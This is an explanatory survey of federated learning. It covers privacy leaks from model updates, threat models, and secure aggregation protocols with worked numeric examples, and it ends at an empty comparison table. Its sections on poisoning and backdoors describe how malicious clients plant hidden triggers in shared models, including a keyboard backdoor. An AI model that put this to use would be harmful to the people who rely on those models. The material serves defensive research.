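# Privacy-preserving federated learning: secure aggregation, user dropouts and resistance to poisoning

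## How federated learning works and who might attack it

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. A central server combines these changes into a better model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph could improve a keyboard or a photo app, but much of it is too private to copy to a data centre.

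*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestions among the uses of federated learning on Android. Apple has used it for Siri's speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard, and other groups have built systems for hospitals' medical records and for fraud detection across banks.

Keeping the data with the clients does not fully protect privacy, because clients compute their changes to the model from that data, and the changes contain some information about it. The server also has little means of telling a client with unusual data from one that is sabotaging the model, because it never sees the data.

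### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. First, the server picks some of the available clients, called the cohort. If the clients are phones, it usually considers only those that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, the cohort downloads the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Third, each client trains the model on its own data in small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the error fastest) and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. The client's update is the difference between the model it ends with and the model it received. Fourth, the server averages the updates. Fifth, it applies the average to the shared model.

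McMahan and colleagues called their version of this procedure federated averaging. Clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the shared model after the round, $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the model client $k$ ends up with, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total for the cohort.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients A, B and C have 100, 300 and 600 examples. After local training, A has 2.5, B has 1.9 and C has 2.2. Weighting each value by the client's share of the examples gives a new shared value of 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 2.14. Applying the same weights to the updates (+0.5, −0.1 and +0.2) gives a change of +0.14.

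Each client may take many training steps before it reports, because phones are limited far more by communication than by computation. McMahan and colleagues found that this took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than having clients report after every step. Averaging parameters can produce a bad model, as it did when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values. But when both networks had started from the same values, the average did better on the full training set than either one. Federated averaging resembles the second case, because every client starts the round from the same shared model.

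Google has since changed how it splits the work between phones and servers for Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and the whole training loop runs on servers inside trusted execution environments. This hardware isolates a program and lets outsiders verify which program is running. Most research on attacks and defences concerns the older arrangement, in which phones keep their data and send only model updates.

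### Phones, institutions and uneven data

In cross-device learning, one of the two main settings, the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues describe a typical population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and training lasting 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. Designers expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out partway through because a battery runs low, a connection fails or the owner picks up the phone.

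In cross-silo learning the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) says there can be as few as two, but usually there are dozens or hundreds. They are almost always online, they hold more data each, and the same ones take part in round after round. One compromised hospital among ten therefore has a large share of every average and can adjust its attack as training goes on, whereas one compromised phone among millions may achieve little.

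In both settings the data is heterogeneous, or non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual statistical assumption that all examples come from one common source. Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways this happens. People write the same letters with different slants. Some labels, such as kangaroos in photographs, occur only in some places. Parked cars look different where it snows. Two users may continue the same half-sentence with different words, so identical inputs have different correct answers. Clients also hold very different amounts of data. Most experiments imitate only one of these effects, by dividing an existing dataset so that each simulated client receives a few of the labels. How closely that resembles real populations is an open question.

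Differences between clients' data slow training and make malicious clients harder to detect, because an honest client with rare data also sends an update that looks unlike the others.

### What an update gives away

A language model is the simplest example of why updates leak. It has a table, called the embedding, with one row of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. To process a sentence, the model looks up the rows for the words in it. It does not use the rows for absent words, so their gradient is zero and training leaves them unchanged. Anyone who can compare the model before and after training can therefore use the changed rows to list the words in the client's data for that session, such as "chemotherapy".

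McMahan and colleagues acknowledged a leak of this kind in a footnote to their original paper. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) treated it as one example of a wider problem, and found that updates also reveal properties unrelated to the model's task. For example, when a model is learning to recognise gender, its updates reveal whether people in the photographs wear glasses.

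*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) points out that the embedding leak yields the words without their order, so the original sentences stay ambiguous. The leak is also less clear in the many language models that use one table both for reading words and for predicting them, because the prediction step changes every row. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) read the words directly from the changed rows when the two tables are separate. When the model shares one table, they have to estimate which words occurred, and the estimate includes false candidates. Their attack then reconstructs whole sentences, as do several others.

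Summing a cohort's updates hides who used each word, but the rows that changed in the sum still show every word that anyone in the cohort used.

### Who might attack, and from where

The server's operator sees the most. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, but its operator studies everything it receives, which without further protection is each client's update in every round. The operator wants to learn whether the clients' data contains a certain record or person or, at worst, to recover the examples themselves. Secure aggregation is the main protection against this. Clients add random vectors, called masks, to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. In the small example above, the server would learn the combined change of +0.14 but none of its three parts.

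A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way to get the same information. Because it supplies the model on which the clients train, it can also shape the updates they send back. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that this is enough to expose a single client's update even when the secure aggregation itself is flawless. Researchers disagree about what else to assume about such a server. Some assume that it can add layers to the model or that it already has similar data. The attack in *No More Guessing* (2026) needs neither and relies only on clients that train on whatever parameters they receive without checking them.

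A curious client sees less, because it receives only the shared model. If it receives two successive versions, it can subtract one from the other and then remove its own contribution. Client C in the example knows that the parameter rose by 0.14 and that its own part was 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so A and B together contributed 0.02. In a cohort of two, the subtraction would expose the other client's update exactly, but in a larger cohort the curious client gets a mixture and usually cannot tell whose data is whose. Shrikanth and colleagues assume that every client receives both versions, which is reasonable for institutions that take part in every round. A phone that takes part once in thousands of rounds may see only one intermediate model.

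A poisoning client tries to change what the model does. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a client that controls its own data, its training procedure and the numbers it sends, and can change all of these from round to round. In this account, the client does not control the server's averaging or honest clients. The threat model in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) explicitly allows the same client to be curious as well.

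Any of these parties may also collude and combine what they know. If A and C give their updates to a server that holds the sum, the server can subtract them to get B's update, and no form of secure aggregation can prevent this. Designers therefore state how many colluders a protocol tolerates, and which ones. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) first assumes that clients may collude but the server will not, on the ground that large, regulated organisations tend to run the servers. An appendix drops this assumption. Other designs split the work between two servers and rely on the two not colluding.

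Poisoners can coordinate too. *XFED* (2026) says earlier work usually assumed that an attacker must compromise around 20% of the clients, and argues that keeping so many machines under joint control is highly impractical. The attackers in *XFED* therefore work without communicating.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting the model through false data or crafted updates. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and then lets training run normally. In update poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Data poisoning always results in some altered update, so update poisoning is at least as powerful, and the difference can be large. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients with update poisoning, and 400 with data poisoning, to make the model give the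 attacker's chosen word half of the time.

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose client A, with a tenth of the data, tries to move the parameter in the example to 5.0 instead of 2.14. It needs a total change of +3.0, so it sends +30. The result is 5.09, which A achieves without knowing anything about B or C. A client that may send anything at all, through fault or malice, is called a Byzantine client. Blanchard and co-workers showed that no weighted average can tolerate even one Byzantine client, and *GuardFed* (2025) cites this result as the starting point for defences.

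Some attackers want to reduce the model's accuracy in general. Others want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model err only on inputs the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the examples of an image classifier that labels all cars with a racing stripe as birds, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with the attacker's word. These backdoors work without any alteration to the photograph or sentence. Because overall accuracy hardly changes, routine testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. In the researchers' experiments, a single attacker in a single round could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task.

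### Why the defences collide

The usual defence against poisoning is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. One such rule takes the median of each parameter, another discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and a third, Krum, keeps an update that lies close to its neighbours. In the example, the median of the three updates is +0.2 whether A sends an honest +0.5 or a hostile +30. But a server that sees only the sum of the three updates can't compute their median or tell that one of them was absurd.

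The central conflict is that defences against poisoning usually compare individual updates, which privacy protections hide. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that robust rules typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates and are designed without regard to privacy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since the server can neither spot an anomalous update nor trace it to its sender.

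The conflict is only partial. Differential privacy, a bound on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, requires the system to limit the size of each client's update, which also restrains a poisoner. A's +30 would shrink to the limit. Avent and colleagues also point to cryptographic proofs that let a client show that a hidden update stays within such a limit, though they regarded the overhead as an open problem.

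Giving up privacy would not make the model safe either. Comparing updates to find malicious ones works well when honest clients' updates resemble one another, but with heterogeneous data they often do not. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained malicious updates to look normal, and these passed detectors that could inspect every update. Secure aggregation therefore accounts for only part of the difficulty of resisting poisoning.

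Proofs come first in the evidence because they establish what any protocol can or cannot guarantee. Laboratory experiments, in which researchers attack and defend their own models, come second. Deployed systems come third because they show which protections work on millions of phones and what drawbacks they have. Surveys of open problems come last.

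## Secure aggregation: how masks hide updates and survive dropouts

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues described the secure aggregation protocol that many later designs start from. They built it for phones, which cannot contact one another directly, so every message must pass through the server. They wanted each client to send at most twice as much data as it would without protection. Google used the protocol, and later a successor called Willow, in the system that Daly and colleagues have now replaced with trusted hardware.

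### Masks that cancel

The protocol works with whole numbers modulo a fixed number R, so counting returns to 0 after R − 1. Each client therefore limits and rescales the values in its update and rounds them to whole numbers. R must be larger than the largest possible sum, or the total could wrap around. Federated averaging weights each update by the client's number of examples, so each client multiplies its update by that number and appends the number to the vector. The server learns the sum of the weighted updates and the total number of examples, and divides the first by the second.

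Suppose R is 100 and three clients hold one number each: 5, 7 and 11. The server should learn only the sum, 23.

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, called a pairwise mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its input and the other client subtracts it. Suppose clients 1 and 2 agree on 20, clients 1 and 3 on 35, and clients 2 and 3 on 60. Client 1 uploads 5 + 20 + 35 = 60. Client 2 uploads 7 − 20 + 60 = 47. Client 3 uploads 11 − 35 − 60 = −84, which is 16 modulo 100. The three uploads add up to 123, or 23 modulo 100, which equals 5 + 7 + 11 because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

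The upload of 16 reveals nothing by itself, since any input from 0 to 99 could have produced it with equal probability. Bonawitz and colleagues state in a general lemma that the uploads look like random numbers except that they have the right total. This holds even if some clients help the server. If client 1 reveals its masks of 20 and 35, the server still lacks the mask of 60 that clients 2 and 3 share, so it learns only that their inputs add up to 18.

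### Short seeds in place of long masks

A real update contains thousands or millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, every client would have to exchange 999 vectors of a million numbers, far more data than the update itself. The protocol avoids this with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Two clients that share a seed can each compute the same mask without exchanging it.

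The two clients agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties establish a shared secret over a channel that others can read. In a toy version, the clients use powers of 5 modulo 23. Client 1 secretly picks 8 and publishes 5⁸, which is 16. Client 2 secretly picks 3 and publishes 5³, which is 10. Client 1 then computes 10⁸ and client 2 computes 16³, and both get 2. The server relays 16 and 10 but never receives either secret exponent. It could find the exponents by trying every possibility when the numbers are this small, but no known method is fast enough on an ordinary computer to recover the 256-bit keys that Bonawitz and colleagues used.

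Each client needs only one secret key, which it combines with every other client's public key to get a different seed for each pair.

### Clients that vanish

If client 3 disappears before uploading, the server holds 60 and 47, which add up to 7 modulo 100. The correct sum of the two remaining inputs is 12. The error comes from the masks of 35 and 60, which client 3's upload would have cancelled. In a vector of a million parameters, every entry would be off by a different random amount, so the round's result would be unusable.

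The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they shared with client 3. But if one of them dropped out before answering, the server would have to ask the remaining clients for that client's seeds too. In the worst case, this would take as many extra rounds as there are clients.

Bonawitz and colleagues instead have every client back up its secret key with the other clients before anyone uploads an update. Each client splits its key into n shares using Shamir's secret sharing. Any t shares, where t is the threshold, can be used to rebuild the key, but t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

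For a threshold of 2, the method makes the secret the value of a straight line at position 0. To share the secret 42 among three clients, the owner picks a random slope, say 17, and calculates modulo 101. The line then has the values 59, 76 and 93 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and each client receives one of them. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore the secret. For example, the first two give 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. Someone who knows only the 59 learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through 59 at position 1. For higher thresholds, the owner uses a curve that takes t points to determine.

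The server reconstructs client 3's secret key from t shares, then combines it with the other clients' public keys to recompute the masks, 35 and 60. Subtracting both from 107 leaves 12. A few more clients can drop out during this process, provided that t remain.

### A second mask for late messages

The backup can expose the input of a client that was only slow. Suppose the server assumes client 3 has dropped out, collects the shares and recomputes the client's masks, and then client 3's upload of 16 arrives. The server can add back 35 and 60 to recover the input, 11, even though it has followed every rule. A malicious server could do this deliberately by falsely claiming that a client had dropped out.

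Each client therefore adds another mask that no other client knows, and distributes shares of this mask's seed along with the shares of its key. If these personal masks are 3, 50 and 14, the uploads become 63, 97 and 30.

During unmasking, the server must declare whether each client's upload arrived. The other clients then send their shares of that client's personal seed if it did, or of its secret key if it did not. An honest client never sends both kinds of share for the same client.

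If all three clients finish, their uploads add up to 190. The server subtracts the personal masks, 3 + 50 + 14 = 67, and gets 123, which is 23 modulo 100. If client 3 drops out before uploading, the other two uploads add up to 63 + 97 = 160. The server subtracts those two clients' personal masks, 3 + 50, and the pairwise masks that no longer cancel, 35 + 60, and gets 12. If client 3's upload of 30 then arrives late, the server can add back 35 and 60 to get 125, which is 25 modulo 100. This is client 3's input plus a personal mask that the server does not have.

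Both kinds of mask predate the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, who say it closely resembles one that Ács and Castelluccia designed in 2011 for electricity meters. In the earlier design, the surviving clients send back their leftover masks as one sum, which is as long as the update itself. If another client disappears during this step, the protocol cannot continue, and repeating the step could expose the personal masks. Bonawitz and colleagues use secret sharing instead, which keeps the recovery messages short and lets the protocol continue when some go missing.

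### The protocol in order

The version for an honest-but-curious server has four rounds of messages:

1. Each client generates two Diffie–Hellman key pairs, one for encrypting messages to other clients and one for deriving masks. It sends the public keys to the server, which waits for at least t clients and then sends all of them the full list.
2. Each client picks a personal seed and splits both this seed and its mask-deriving secret key into shares. It encrypts one share of each for every other client, and the server forwards the shares without being able to read them.
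3. Each client computes its masks and uploads its masked update.
4. The server announces which uploads arrived, and the remaining clients send the matching shares. With t answers, the server rebuilds the masks and removes them from the sum.

In the third round, client $u$ uploads

$$y_u = x_u + \mathrm{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v>u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v<u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) \pmod R$$

Here $x_u$ is the client's update, $b_u$ is its personal seed, $s_{u,v}$ is the seed it shares with client $v$, and PRG is the pseudorandom generator. The sums run over the clients that completed the second round.

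The effect of a dropout depends on when it happens. If a client leaves before completing the second round, the other clients don't include a mask for it, so the server has nothing to correct. If it leaves between the second and third rounds, the server must rebuild all of that client's pairwise masks. If it leaves after uploading its update, the update still counts, because the other clients hold the shares needed to remove its personal mask.

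### What the proof guarantees

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that if an honest-but-curious server and fewer than t clients pool everything they see, they learn only what follows from those clients' own updates and the sum of the other clients' updates. If fewer than t clients upload, the server and the colluding clients learn nothing about the other updates. Clients that collude without the server learn nothing from the protocol about anyone else's update, whatever the value of t.

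The proof works by simulation. Bonawitz and colleagues construct a program that receives only the colluders' updates and the sum of the other users' updates, and writes a fake record of everything the server and the colluders would have seen. If no efficient test can distinguish the fake record from a real one, the real one cannot contain usable information beyond the sum.

The proof turns the real record into the fake one in small steps. It replaces the agreed encryption keys with random ones, the encrypted shares with encrypted zeros, the colluders' shares with shares of zero, and the generator's output with truly random numbers. Nobody can detect these changes as long as the key agreement, the encryption, the secret sharing and the generator are each secure. The final uploads are random numbers with the correct total, so anyone who knows that total could have written them.

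The guarantee therefore holds only if these components are secure. Shamir's scheme is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but an attacker who could break Diffie–Hellman could recompute the seeds from the public keys.

### What changes with a malicious server

A malicious server could invent clients. If it simulates every client except client 3, it receives all the shares of client 3's secrets and can remove both kinds of mask. The stronger version of the protocol therefore assumes a key registry, in which each client registers an identity and a signing key. Clients sign the public keys they send in the first round and check one another's signatures, so the server cannot substitute its own keys for theirs.

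Phones do not normally have such a registry. In an earlier workshop paper, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) proposed trusting the server only for the key exchange. They argued that the code for this step is small enough for the public to audit, and that an operator could also hand the step to a third party or run it in trusted hardware. An attacker who breaks into the server after the exchange gains nothing, even with a log of all messages.

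A registry also does not help if the server's operator can register its own devices. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes an attack in which the server places its target in a cohort where it controls every other device, then subtracts the updates it already knows from the sum. The proof does not rule this out because it assumes that enough clients are honest, which the clients cannot verify.

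Even with a registry, the server can lie about who dropped out. It might tell some clients that client 3 has dropped out and others that it has not, to collect shares of both of client 3's secrets. The stronger version adds a consistency check before unmasking. Each client signs the list of survivors it received and releases no shares until it has seen at least t valid signatures on that same list.

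The threshold t has to be high enough that two different lists cannot both collect t signatures. An honest client signs only one list, but a colluding client can sign both. If c of the n clients collude, the server can gather at most n + c signatures across the two lists, so the protocol is safe if 2t is greater than n + c.

With 1,000 clients and no colluders, a threshold of 501 is enough, so up to 499 clients can drop out. Tolerating 333 colluders raises the threshold to 667, which allows at most 333 dropouts and ensures that the sum includes at least 334 honest clients. The workshop version had no consistency check and required higher thresholds of two thirds of the clients if the server lies about dropouts, and four fifths if it can also read some clients' memory.

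The proof for this version also assumes the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a perfectly random function. The proof needs this assumption because the server can decide which users to drop after seeing the masked updates.

The consistency check covers only the list of survivors. A server can still send different models to different clients, which is how Pasquini and colleagues exposed a single update. The protocol in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds short tags to check the aggregate as well.

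### What it costs

Clients send less than twice as much data as they would without protection if the update is long compared with the size of the cohort. For 2¹⁰ (1,024) clients, 2²⁰ (about a million) values and 16 bits per value, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client sends 1.73 times as much. Most of the increase comes from making each value longer. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can be 26 bits long, so every masked value must also have 26 bits, which alone makes the upload 1.63 times as large. Keys and shares account for the remaining increase of about 0.1.

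For 2¹⁴ (16,384) clients and 2²⁴ (about 17 million) values, the factor is 1.98. It rises to 3.62 with the same number of clients but only 2²⁰ values, because each client still exchanges keys and shares with all the others.

The server's computation is a bigger problem. In the worst case it grows with the square of the number of clients, multiplied by the length of the update. Bonawitz and colleagues measured a single-threaded Java prototype on a workstation, with updates of 100,000 values and without network delays. The clients that dropped out did so at the most expensive moment, after sharing their keys and before uploading. The server's total running times were:

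| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

A client needed 0.85 seconds in a cohort of 500 and 1.7 seconds in a cohort of 1,000, and dropouts hardly changed this.

Nearly all the computing time goes into expanding seeds into masks. The server recomputes one personal mask for each client that finishes and, for each client that drops out, one pairwise mask per surviving client. With 1,000 clients and no dropouts, that is 1,000 masks. With 100 dropouts it is 900 + 100 × 900 = 90,900, and with 300 it is 210,700. Going from 100 to 300 dropouts multiplies the number of masks by 2.3, and the measured time rose by the same factor. Doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the number of masks, but the measured time only about tripled.

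These times exclude network communication. When Bonawitz and colleagues ran the prototype across separate data centres, with fewer than 1% of clients failing, the server took 15 seconds for 500 clients and 28 seconds for 1,000. Each client transferred about 1 megabyte.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), an account of Google's first production system, reports that 6% to 10% of phones dropped out of a round on average, so the server usually selected 130% of the number it needed. One model, which predicted the next word on Gboard, had about 1.4 million parameters, and its rounds took two to three minutes. If the prototype's running time grew in proportion to update length, a cohort of 1,000 phones with 10% dropouts would keep one processor core busy for about 42 minutes for a model this size.

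Google's engineers dealt with this by limiting each run of the protocol to a few hundred phones and then adding the groups' sums without secure aggregation. If 10% of clients drop out, splitting 500 clients into five groups of 100 cuts the number of pairwise masks the server must rebuild from 22,500 to 4,500. But the server then sees five sums instead of one, and each hides a client's update among fewer others.

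*LightSecAgg* (2021) calls the rebuilding of pairwise masks a major bottleneck and changes how the server removes masks. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduces each client's work, which in the 2017 protocol grows in proportion to cohort size.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that the server learns nothing except the sum, but the sum itself can reveal information about the inputs. If the three clients in the example could hold only numbers from 0 to 33 and the sum was 0, the server would know that every input was 0. Sums of real updates reveal individual inputs less readily, but researchers have recovered training examples from them in experiments. Bonawitz and colleagues recognised this risk and suggested adding noise for applications that need a stronger guarantee.

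The proof also covers only privacy, not the correctness of the sum. A malicious client can distribute inconsistent shares or send malformed messages that make other clients abort, and the server may then learn no sum. Bonawitz and colleagues left identifying the malicious client to future work, noting that this often takes several extra rounds.

Clients can also lie about their inputs. If client 3 enters 90 instead of 11, the masks still cancel, and the server recovers 5 + 7 + 90 = 102, or 2 modulo 100. The server can discard an obviously absurd result and repeat the round with other clients, but it will probably miss a client that only doubles its true values. Cryptographic proofs that inputs stay within the limit were impractical in 2017, when Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that a single proof would take more resources than the whole protocol.

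## Cheaper protocols and proven limits on handling dropouts

Handling dropouts takes a lot of computation in the 2017 protocol because the server must rebuild pairwise masks. Later protocols reduce the number of masks, the number of times a client must be online, or both. Most recent ones also rely on helpers that the 2017 protocol did not need.

### Fewer partners for each client

Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) introduced the protocol usually called SecAgg+ in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*. It keeps both kinds of mask but gives each client a limited number of neighbours, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the cohort's size. A client agrees on pairwise masks only with its neighbours and gives shares of its secrets only to them. If a client drops out, the server collects shares from its neighbours and rebuilds only the masks the client had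 in common with them.

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, the same work under a slightly different title, has an example with 10,000 clients, each of which communicates with 3% of the others, or about 300. If 500 clients dropped out after sharing their keys, the server in the 2017 protocol would have to rebuild 500 × 9,500 = 4.75 million pairwise masks. When each client communicates with only about 300 others, about 285 of whom remain, the server rebuilds about 500 × 285 = 142,500.

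The cheaper protocol gives a weaker guarantee. Masks cancel within any disconnected group of clients, so if colluders and dropouts split the network into such groups, the server can learn each group's sum. Choosing neighbours at random makes this very unlikely. In the example, each honest client's update is summed with at least 5,000 others, provided that no more than 5% of clients collude and no more than 5% drop out. The 2017 protocol can tolerate about a third of clients colluding and about a third dropping out.

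### Sums that pass from group to group

*Turbo-Aggregate* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) does away with pairwise masks. It divides the users at random into small groups that work one after another. Each group passes a running total to the next, and the server receives only the final total.

Suppose a user holds the value 5 and the next group has two members. The server first sends the user a random mask, say 10, which the user adds to the value to get 15. The user then picks two random numbers that add up to zero, +7 and −7, and sends 22 to one member and 8 to the other. Neither number alone reveals the 15, but their average is 15, so the group as a whole can pass it on. At the end, the server subtracts all the masks it handed out.

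If one of the two members disappears, half of the average is missing. The user therefore draws a line through 22 at position 1 and 8 at position 2, and extends it to positions 3 and 4, where its values are −6 and −20. The first member gets 22 and −6, and the second gets 8 and −20. Either member's pair determines the line, so the following group can fill in what a missing member should have sent. This works as long as at least half of each group remains. Nobody has to contact the server or earlier groups again.

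So and colleagues tested the protocol with up to 200 users on Amazon's cloud servers. It ran up to 40 times faster than the 2017 protocol, and its running time hardly changed as more users dropped out. But each user sends four vectors, each as long as the update, to every member of the next group. The groups also have to run one after another, so a larger cohort means more stages.

The protocol tolerates collusion by just under half of the users if everyone is honest-but-curious. Sending more redundant values would let it survive the loss of almost two thirds of the users, but would lower the limit on colluders to about a third. In the basic version, a server that colludes with one user can remove its own masks from the running total that this user received and learn the sum for all groups up to two stages earlier. A variant by So and colleagues prevents this by having the users choose the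 masks and secret-share them.

### One combined mask

LightSecAgg gives each client a single random mask. Before uploading its masked update, the client encodes the mask into shares and sends one to every other client. The surviving clients then help the server recover the sum of the masks without reconstructing any individual mask.

This is possible because adding shares of different secrets gives shares of their sum. Suppose clients 1 and 2 upload updates with masks of 42 and 10, and client 3 drops out. The shares of 42 at positions 1 and 2 are 59 and 76, as in the earlier example of secret sharing, and the shares of 10 are 15 and 20. Client 1 sends the server 59 + 15 = 74, and client 2 sends 76 + 20 = 96. The server calculates 2 × 74 − 96 = 52, which is the sum of the two masks, 42 + 10.

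Client 3's mask never enters the calculation, so the server has no extra masks to rebuild when clients drop out. However, clients send much more data beforehand, because the shares must encode a mask as long as the update rather than just a short key and seed.

### One setup for many rounds

Each of these protocols computes one sum, but training needs hundreds or thousands. According to *Flamingo* (2023), clients in SecAgg+ have to establish new secrets with several others for every sum. The Flamingo protocol requires this only once. A random subset of clients, called decryptors, then helps the server remove the masks in each round, including those left by dropouts. A client that contributes data sends only one message per round.

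The server now depends on a committee with an honest majority. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) point out two further requirements in *Willow*. Every client needs an entry in a key registry, and a large fraction of the clients chosen in advance for each round must be online at the right time. They consider this unrealistic for clients that come and go. They also cite Flamingo's server time as about 2.5 seconds for 1,000 clients.

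A reusable setup is worthwhile only for clients that return often. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) illustrate this in *OPA* with LERNA, another protocol with a reusable setup. With 20,000 clients and updates of 50,000 values, each LERNA client sends about 2 gigabytes during setup and 0.91 megabytes per round afterwards. Their own protocol has no setup and requires each client to send 2.36 megabytes per round, so a LERNA client sends less data in total only after more than 1,300 rounds.

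### One message, then leave

Waiting for other clients causes dropouts. In an example from Bell-Clark and colleagues, 10 clients contact a server each second. Gathering 10,000 clients takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may have left by then. In a one-shot protocol, a client sends one message and can leave immediately.

A server that can unmask sums without further help could unmask the sums of many different subsets of clients, then subtract one sum from another to isolate a single client's update. One-shot protocols therefore need a party that will help unmask only one sum per round.

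Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's protocol, one-shot private aggregation (OPA), uses a committee of clients that can change every round. Each client expands a short seed into a mask, adds the mask to its update, and sends the result to the server along with encrypted shares of the seed for the committee. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server, which uses these totals to reconstruct the sum of the seeds.

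The protocol uses a generator that expands the sum of the seeds into the sum of the masks. A toy version multiplies the seed by 3 and by 7. Seed 4 gives (12, 28), seed 5 gives (15, 35), and the sum of the seeds, 9, gives (27, 63), the sum of the two masks. In this toy version, anyone could recover the seed from its mask. The real generator rounds its results to prevent this. The rounding introduces small errors, which the encoding of the updates allows for.

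The server therefore expands one combined seed, however many clients drop out. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou measured 0.31 seconds of server computation for 1,000 clients. Colluders and dropouts together must make up less than a third of the committee. The protocol requires responses from so many committee members that a malicious server cannot get enough answers for two different lists of clients, much as the 2017 protocol does with signatures.

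Willow uses encryption that lets the server add encrypted values. Each client encrypts its update with a new key, encrypts that key with the committee's public key, and sends both to the server. The server adds the encrypted updates and separately adds the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, which can be used to decrypt only the sum of the updates. The committee's decryption work does not depend on the length of the update. A second server can replace the committee, as long as it does not collude with the first.

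A malicious client could exploit the addition. If three honest clients have the keys 4, 6 and 9, an attacker who sees the first two encrypted keys can submit an encryption of −10 without knowing either key. The four keys then add up to 9, which unlocks the third client's update. To prevent this, Willow requires each client to prove that it knows the key it encrypted. The server needs up to 407 milliseconds to check one proof, or almost seven minutes of processor time for 1,000 clients, compared with 2.5 seconds for Flamingo. But it can check the proofs in parallel as they arrive, and Bell-Clark and colleagues estimate that a sum over a million clients would cost less than 50 cents. Each client uploads 494 kilobytes for an update of 100,000 values.

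If the server may be malicious, Willow also needs verifiers to check that the server has counted no contribution more than once. Clients that contribute data do not need a key registry, but without one the server can invent clients. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou object that when a committee member drops out, the server learns that member's secret key, so it is unclear how a committee could serve for many rounds. Bell-Clark and colleagues, however, expect a committee to spread the work of generating its keys over many sums.

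Work in 2026 has concentrated on the committee. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the committee's total work from linear in the number of clients to logarithmic. For 8 million clients, the committee checks a proof of less than 60 kilobytes in under a second. The paper also identifies a gap in Willow's security proof and closes it by showing that the clients' proofs need a stronger property to rule out the attack with the −10. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) makes the committee's traffic with the server independent of both the number of clients and the length of the update. With 1,024 clients, the server sends the committee less than a hundredth as much data as in Flamingo or Willow.

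The table compares the main protocols, counting one round each time the server, or the next group, waits for messages. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou count eight rounds for each of the first two protocols because they count messages in each direction separately. The count for Willow's committee follows *DisAgg* (2026), which describes two setup rounds and two decryption rounds.

| Protocol | Messages from a contributing client | Rounds | Dropouts tolerated | Colluders tolerated, besides the server | Secure against a malicious server? |
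|---|---|---|---|---|---|
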